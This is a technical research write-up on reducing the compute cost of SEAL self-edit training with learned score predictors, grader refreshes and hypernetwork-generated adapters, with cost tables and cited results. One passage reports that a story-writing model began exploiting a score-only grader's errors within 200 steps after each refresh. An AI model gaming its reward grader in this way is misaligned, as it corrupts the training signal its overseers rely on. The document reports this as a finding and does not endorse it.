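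The predictor takes a passage C and a self-edit SE and returns one number, f(C, SE). The simplest version is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a number instead of a word. By the earlier estimate, an H100 reads 500 tokens in about 0.02 seconds, so scoring 750 candidates would take 15 seconds. Training the predictor on 2,000 examples would take only a few minutes of computation. Producing the labels would take nearly all the compute, because each one requires an inner loop.

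SEAL has to rank candidates for the same passage, so the predictor should train on pairs from the same passage. If candidate i scored higher than candidate j, the loss for that pair is

loss = ln(1 + e^(fⱼ − fᵢ))

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two predictions. The loss is 0.31 if the predictor puts the better candidate ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts it behind by 1. Anything that raises both predictions equally, such as an easy passage, cancels out.

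Fifteen candidates for a passage give 105 pairs, though many of them will be tied. The software can skip ties and give more weight to large gaps, since a gap of one answer could easily be due to chance. For ARC, the predictor would instead have to estimate each candidate's chance of solving the puzzle.

It may be better to withhold the test questions from the predictor. A self-edit that happens to cover the five questions gets a high label, but a predictor given only the passage can't identify which facts the test covers. Over many passages, it has to learn what makes a self-edit useful in general. With enough scores to learn from, its ranking could then be closer to true usefulness than the individual scores are.

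### Which candidates should still get a full score?

A predictor will make its worst mistakes on texts unlike its training examples. One way to spot such texts is to train several predictors from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Suppose they give candidate A an average of 1.2 with a spread of 0.1, candidate B an average of 1.0 with a spread of 0.6, and candidate C an average of −0.5 with a spread of 0.2. A is probably the best, but B could easily be better, so the inner loop is worth running on both and probably not on C.

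For a SQuAD round, the model could write 15 candidates for each of 50 passages. The software would then run one inner loop on each of three candidates per passage: the two that the predictor ranks highest and a third chosen for another reason. That takes 150 inner loops, or 2.4 GPU-hours instead of 12. For each passage, the outer loop would train only on the candidate with the best measured score, so the predictor would affect which candidates are tested but its predictions would never be used as rewards. All 150 scores would become new labels for the predictor.

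The third candidate could be the most uncertain one or a random one. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared similar choices for improving a language model that graded short stories. Picking the stories whose repeated grades varied most, or those on which the grader disagreed most with an expert, improved the grader no more than picking at random. They tested this only with examples used to build the grader's prompt, so uncertain examples might still help a predictor that learns by fine-tuning. Random picks are still the better default because they also show how well the predictor ranks candidates it would otherwise reject.

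### Predictors for other kinds of training

A datamodel takes a list of the examples a model was trained on and predicts how that model will answer one test question. To fit one, researchers train many models on different subsets of the same data. Datamodels don't suit SEAL's outer loop, because almost every self-edit is a new text. A datamodel could show which lines of one self-edit help, by training on different subsets of those lines, but that would need many more fine-tunes for a single candidate.

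Predictors of training settings are closer to the ARC task. In *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, Ferreira (2025) trained surrogate models on results from earlier tasks to stand in for actual fine-tuning runs. Given a new dataset, the surrogates select a pretrained model and fine-tuning settings, with no trial runs or after a few. Ferreira developed them for images, where one popular library offers over 700 pretrained classifiers, and extended the approach to language models. On datasets the surrogates hadn't seen, the models and settings they selected could beat fine-tuning a large general-purpose model.

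An ARC self-edit is also a short list of settings, so a surrogate could take them and a description of the puzzle as input. But SEAL's single round produced at most 165 scores from 11 puzzles, which is too few puzzles to show much about how the best settings vary between them. If the same settings work for most puzzles, as the researchers assumed in choosing a small training set, the surrogate could ignore the puzzle and learn from far fewer scores.

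### Refreshing the predictor during training

Labels become outdated as the outer loop changes the model, and the model starts writing texts that the predictor wasn't trained on. Ye and Benton tested a way to deal with these unfamiliar texts. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, and a second copy of Qwen3-8B graded them. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert with limited time.

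They first fine-tuned the grader on the expert's written assessments of stories from the untrained writer. The writer then trained against the grader for a few hundred steps. After that, the expert assessed a new batch of stories, the grader trained on those assessments, and the writer resumed training.

The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the improvement from training the writer directly on the expert's grades. That training took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The last column shows how much compute the initial assessments would take if each one were a SEAL inner loop.

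| Grader | Initial assessments | Refresh | Improvement achieved | Initial cost as inner loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | – | – | 8% | – |
| Fine-tuned, smallest batches | 3,000 | 1,500 every 500 steps | About 80% | 48 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuned, medium batches | 9,000 | 4,500 every 500 steps | About 80% | 144 GPU-hours |
| Fine-tuned, largest batches | 20,000 | 10,000 every 800 steps | 100% | 320 GPU-hours |

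In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment research. It achieved the full improvement with 3,000 initial assessments and 1,500 more every 250 steps. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the gap between 80% and 100% could partly reflect unstable runs.

They also tried updating only the grader's instructions. With the stories, rewriting the rubric after each batch of assessments gave up to 35% of the improvement, using about 3,000 assessments in total. Most of the gain came before the second rewrite. Fine-tuning the grader needed more data at first, partly because the first few examples tended to make it agree less with the expert.

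The most important result for SEAL came when Ye and Benton trained the story grader to predict only the scores, without the expert's written comments. The writer then began exploiting the grader's errors within 200 steps after every refresh, even with the largest batches. SEAL's inner loop also returns a number without an explanation, so a SEAL predictor would start with the weaker kind of label.

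The inner loop could supply more than its final score, though, because it answers every question and the software could record the probability of each correct answer. A predictor could learn to estimate the result for each question, for example by reading the question and predicting whether training on the self-edit would correct the model's answer. This would lose the advantage of hiding the questions from the predictor, but five detailed labels per fine-tune might be more useful than one average. Nobody has compared the two approaches for self-edits.

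The refresh intervals are harder to transfer to SEAL. Its outer loop takes about ten training steps per round, so its main run is far shorter than 250 steps. SEAL also trains on chosen examples, whereas Ye and Benton used GRPO, and the two methods can change a model by different amounts per step. Refreshing after every round would be a natural starting point for SEAL, since each round already produces new candidates.

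Unlike an expert's opinion of a story, a self-edit's score can also become outdated as the model that writes it improves. A SEAL predictor would therefore need new scores for some old self-edits as well as for new ones.

Ye and Benton's precautions do apply here. In the experiments with rubrics, they had the expert assess about 100 outputs every 50 steps and refreshed the grader when quality fell. They checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They also found that measuring the correlation between grader and expert on outputs for the same prompt took around 1,000 samples. With one inner loop per sample, that would take 16 GPU-hours, more than a SEAL round.

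### When do the labels pay for themselves?

At 57.6 GPU-seconds per inner loop, 2,000 labels cost

2,000 × 57.6 / 3,600 = 32 GPU-hours

SEAL's two rounds took 24 GPU-hours. A predictor that needed this many labels would have taken more compute than the entire run, even if it worked perfectly.

Let K be the number of labels collected before the predictor is used, L the number of inner loops that an ordinary run would need, and q the share of those that the predictor's run still performs. The predictor saves compute if

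K + qL < L, or L > K / (1 − q)

The schedule above leaves 150 of the usual 750 inner loops, so q is 0.2. For 2,000 labels, L must exceed 2,500, which is three and a third SEAL rounds. The next table gives total GPU-hours.

| Rounds | Ordinary SEAL | Predictor with 2,000 labels | Predictor with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 36.8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 48 | 41.6 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 120 | 56 | 32 |
| 50 | 600 | 152 | 128 |

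The number of labels has a large effect on total compute in a short run but very little in a long one. A single pass over every SQuAD passage would take about 4,800 GPU-hours with full scores, or 992 with 2,000 labels and a fifth of the inner loops.

These totals assume that the predictor's shortlist usually contains a candidate as good as the one full scoring would choose. They also include all the initial labels as extra compute. If the first rounds used ordinary scoring, the scores would both improve the model and train the predictor. The four "Rewrite" rounds at Carnegie Mellon took 3,000 fine-tunes. A predictor trained on the first 1,500 could have reduced the remaining 1,500 to 300, saving about 19 GPU-hours at SEAL's speed.

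Packing several fine-tunes together would reduce the compute needed for labels and full scores by the same factor. The break-even point would therefore still come after three and a third rounds, but there would be less compute to save. For an experiment the size of SEAL's, packing is the more sensible choice.

### Generating the adapter in one pass

Several hypernetworks can already turn a document into an adapter. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Sakana AI built for Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion weights. The frozen language model processes the document, and the hypernetwork compresses each layer's activations into eight vectors, whatever the document's length. It then turns each vector into one row of A and one column of B, which gives a rank-8 adapter.

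The hypernetwork learns by context distillation. For a question x about a document c, the software compares two predictions of the answer y:

p(y | x, c; θ) and p(y | x; θ + H(c))

The hypernetwork generates an adapter, H(c), for a document. Training changes the hypernetwork so that the model's prediction with the adapter, but without the document, moves closer to the original model's prediction with the document in its prompt. After training on about 3.2 million documents, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new document without further training.

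Charakorn and colleagues compared it with ordinary context distillation, which trains a separate adapter for each document. On 100 SQuAD examples, they measured performance as a fraction of what the model achieves with the passage in its prompt.

| Method | Time per update | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 8.8 seconds | 0.988 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.09 seconds | 0.866 |
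| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 631 seconds | 0.650 |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 129 seconds | 0.506 |

The first row is an upper limit, since a user's question isn't available in advance. The hypernetwork beats the realistic alternatives by a wide margin, although Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would eventually overtake it with hundreds or thousands of generated questions.

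In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage for Qwen3-8B. They measured F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, on passages with 15 questions each. With no passage, the model scored 23.2. Fine-tuning on five sets of generated questions and answers took 29.3 seconds and raised the score to 33.0, while SHINE took 0.3 seconds and reached 55.6. Longer fine-tuning on ten sets scored slightly higher than SHINE, at 58.5, but took 187 seconds.

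Liu and colleagues also list SHINE's SQuAD score of 63.6 beside SEAL's 58.2. The scores aren't comparable because SHINE's is an F1 score for Qwen3-8B with a separate adapter for each passage, while SEAL's is the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 marked correct after one full fine-tune of Qwen2.5 on 200 passages together.

Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of compute. Doc-to-LoRA took about five days on eight H200s, or 960 GPU-hours, which is 40 times as many as SEAL's two rounds took. A different language model needs a new hypernetwork. Liu and colleagues used eight A100s to train SHINE, first on six billion tokens and then to answer questions, but they don't say how long this took.

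If SEAL used generated adapters to compute its reward, the training part of each inner loop would take a fraction of a second. The repeats would also be unnecessary, because the same text always produces the same adapter. A round would fall from 12 GPU-hours to about 2.7 if training takes 10 of the 28.8 seconds, or to about 0.6 if it takes 25. A hypernetwork that took 960 GPU-hours to train would then need roughly 85 to 105 rounds to save as much compute as its training used.

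SHINE's published hypernetwork works with Qwen3-8B, the model that the Carnegie Mellon team started from, so testing it on self-edits wouldn't require training a new one. But the outer loop changes the model's weights, and the hypernetwork was trained to write adapters for the original weights. The simplest solution is to keep an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B for testing and train a separate copy to write the self-edits.

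### Would a generated adapter rank self-edits correctly?

Current hypernetworks probably cannot predict the score or the weight update, because their training goal differs from what SEAL measures. Doc-to-LoRA learns to reproduce the answers the model would give with the text in its prompt. If it did this perfectly, it would give a self-edit the same score as putting the self-edit in the prompt, which takes less work. It would also have the same main weakness, a preference for self-edits that copy the passage.

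Results on unedited SQuAD passages show how large the disagreement could be, since a copied passage is a poor self-edit for SEAL's fine-tune but an excellent one for a hypernetwork. SHINE raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 22.0 to 63.6 using only the passage, while Zweiger and colleagues gained less than one percentage point by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on passages alone. The models and measures differ, but the gap is far too big for those differences to explain all of it.

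The generated adapters themselves are also very different from the fine-tuned ones. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, compared the two for the same SQuAD passages. Size here is the overall magnitude of the change to the weights, and similarity is the average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages.

| Model | Adapter | Size | Similarity between passages |
|---|---|---|---|
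| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on the passage | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Gemma2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Gemma2-2B | Fine-tuned on the passage | 5.6 | 0.005 |

SHINE's adapters are about 25 times as large as the fine-tuned ones, and most of each adapter is the same for every passage, while fine-tuned adapters for different passages have almost nothing in common. These differences don't show how well SHINE would rank self-edits, since two different adapters can lead to the same answers. The part that varies between passages is also large. If each SHINE adapter is a shared component plus an unrelated passage-specific one, a similarity of 0.888 between adapters means the passage-specific component has a size of about 70, eight times that of a whole fine-tuned adapter. But five self-edits about one passage would differ much less than 500 passages do, and Yang and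 colleagues didn't compare texts about the same passage.

Liu and colleagues found that SHINE works better on texts that are shorter or easier for the model to predict. Using it as a reward might therefore favour short, predictable self-edits, even though SEAL got better results when the prompt called for a longer list.

Generated adapters can also suppress knowledge the model already has. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the original questions. The model scored 0.201 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.211 after ordinary distillation on it, but only 0.096 with Doc-to-LoRA's adapter. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about its input text. A self-edit that omitted a well-known fact could therefore score lower with a generated adapter than with real fine-tuning, which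 would leave the model's knowledge of that fact intact.

None of these hypernetworks would help with ARC, where a self-edit contains training settings rather than facts to store.

A hypernetwork could learn to imitate SEAL's fine-tuning instead. Each past inner loop produces an adapter as well as a score, and the hypernetwork could learn to generate adapters that lead the model to give the same answers as it does with the fine-tuned ones. Those answers would provide much more detail than a score alone, but training would require a large collection of fine-tunes, so the break-even problem returns. Charakorn and colleagues suggest a less ambitious approach for future work, starting ordinary training from the generated adapter. In SEAL, that might shorten the inner loop while keeping some of the effects of real training.

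The newer hypernetwork in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates adapter weights for all layers together, while Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer separately. Another newer system, *vSFT* (2026), is closer to self-edits because it uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's written feedback.

That use suggests a way around the ranking problem. If a system also used generated adapters for its lasting updates, the score from a generated adapter would be the full score, because it would measure the kind of update the system makes. The outer loop would then teach the model to write texts that suit the hypernetwork. Such a system would no longer use SEAL's fine-tuning, and researchers would have to show that giving the hypernetwork self-edits works better than giving it the original passage.
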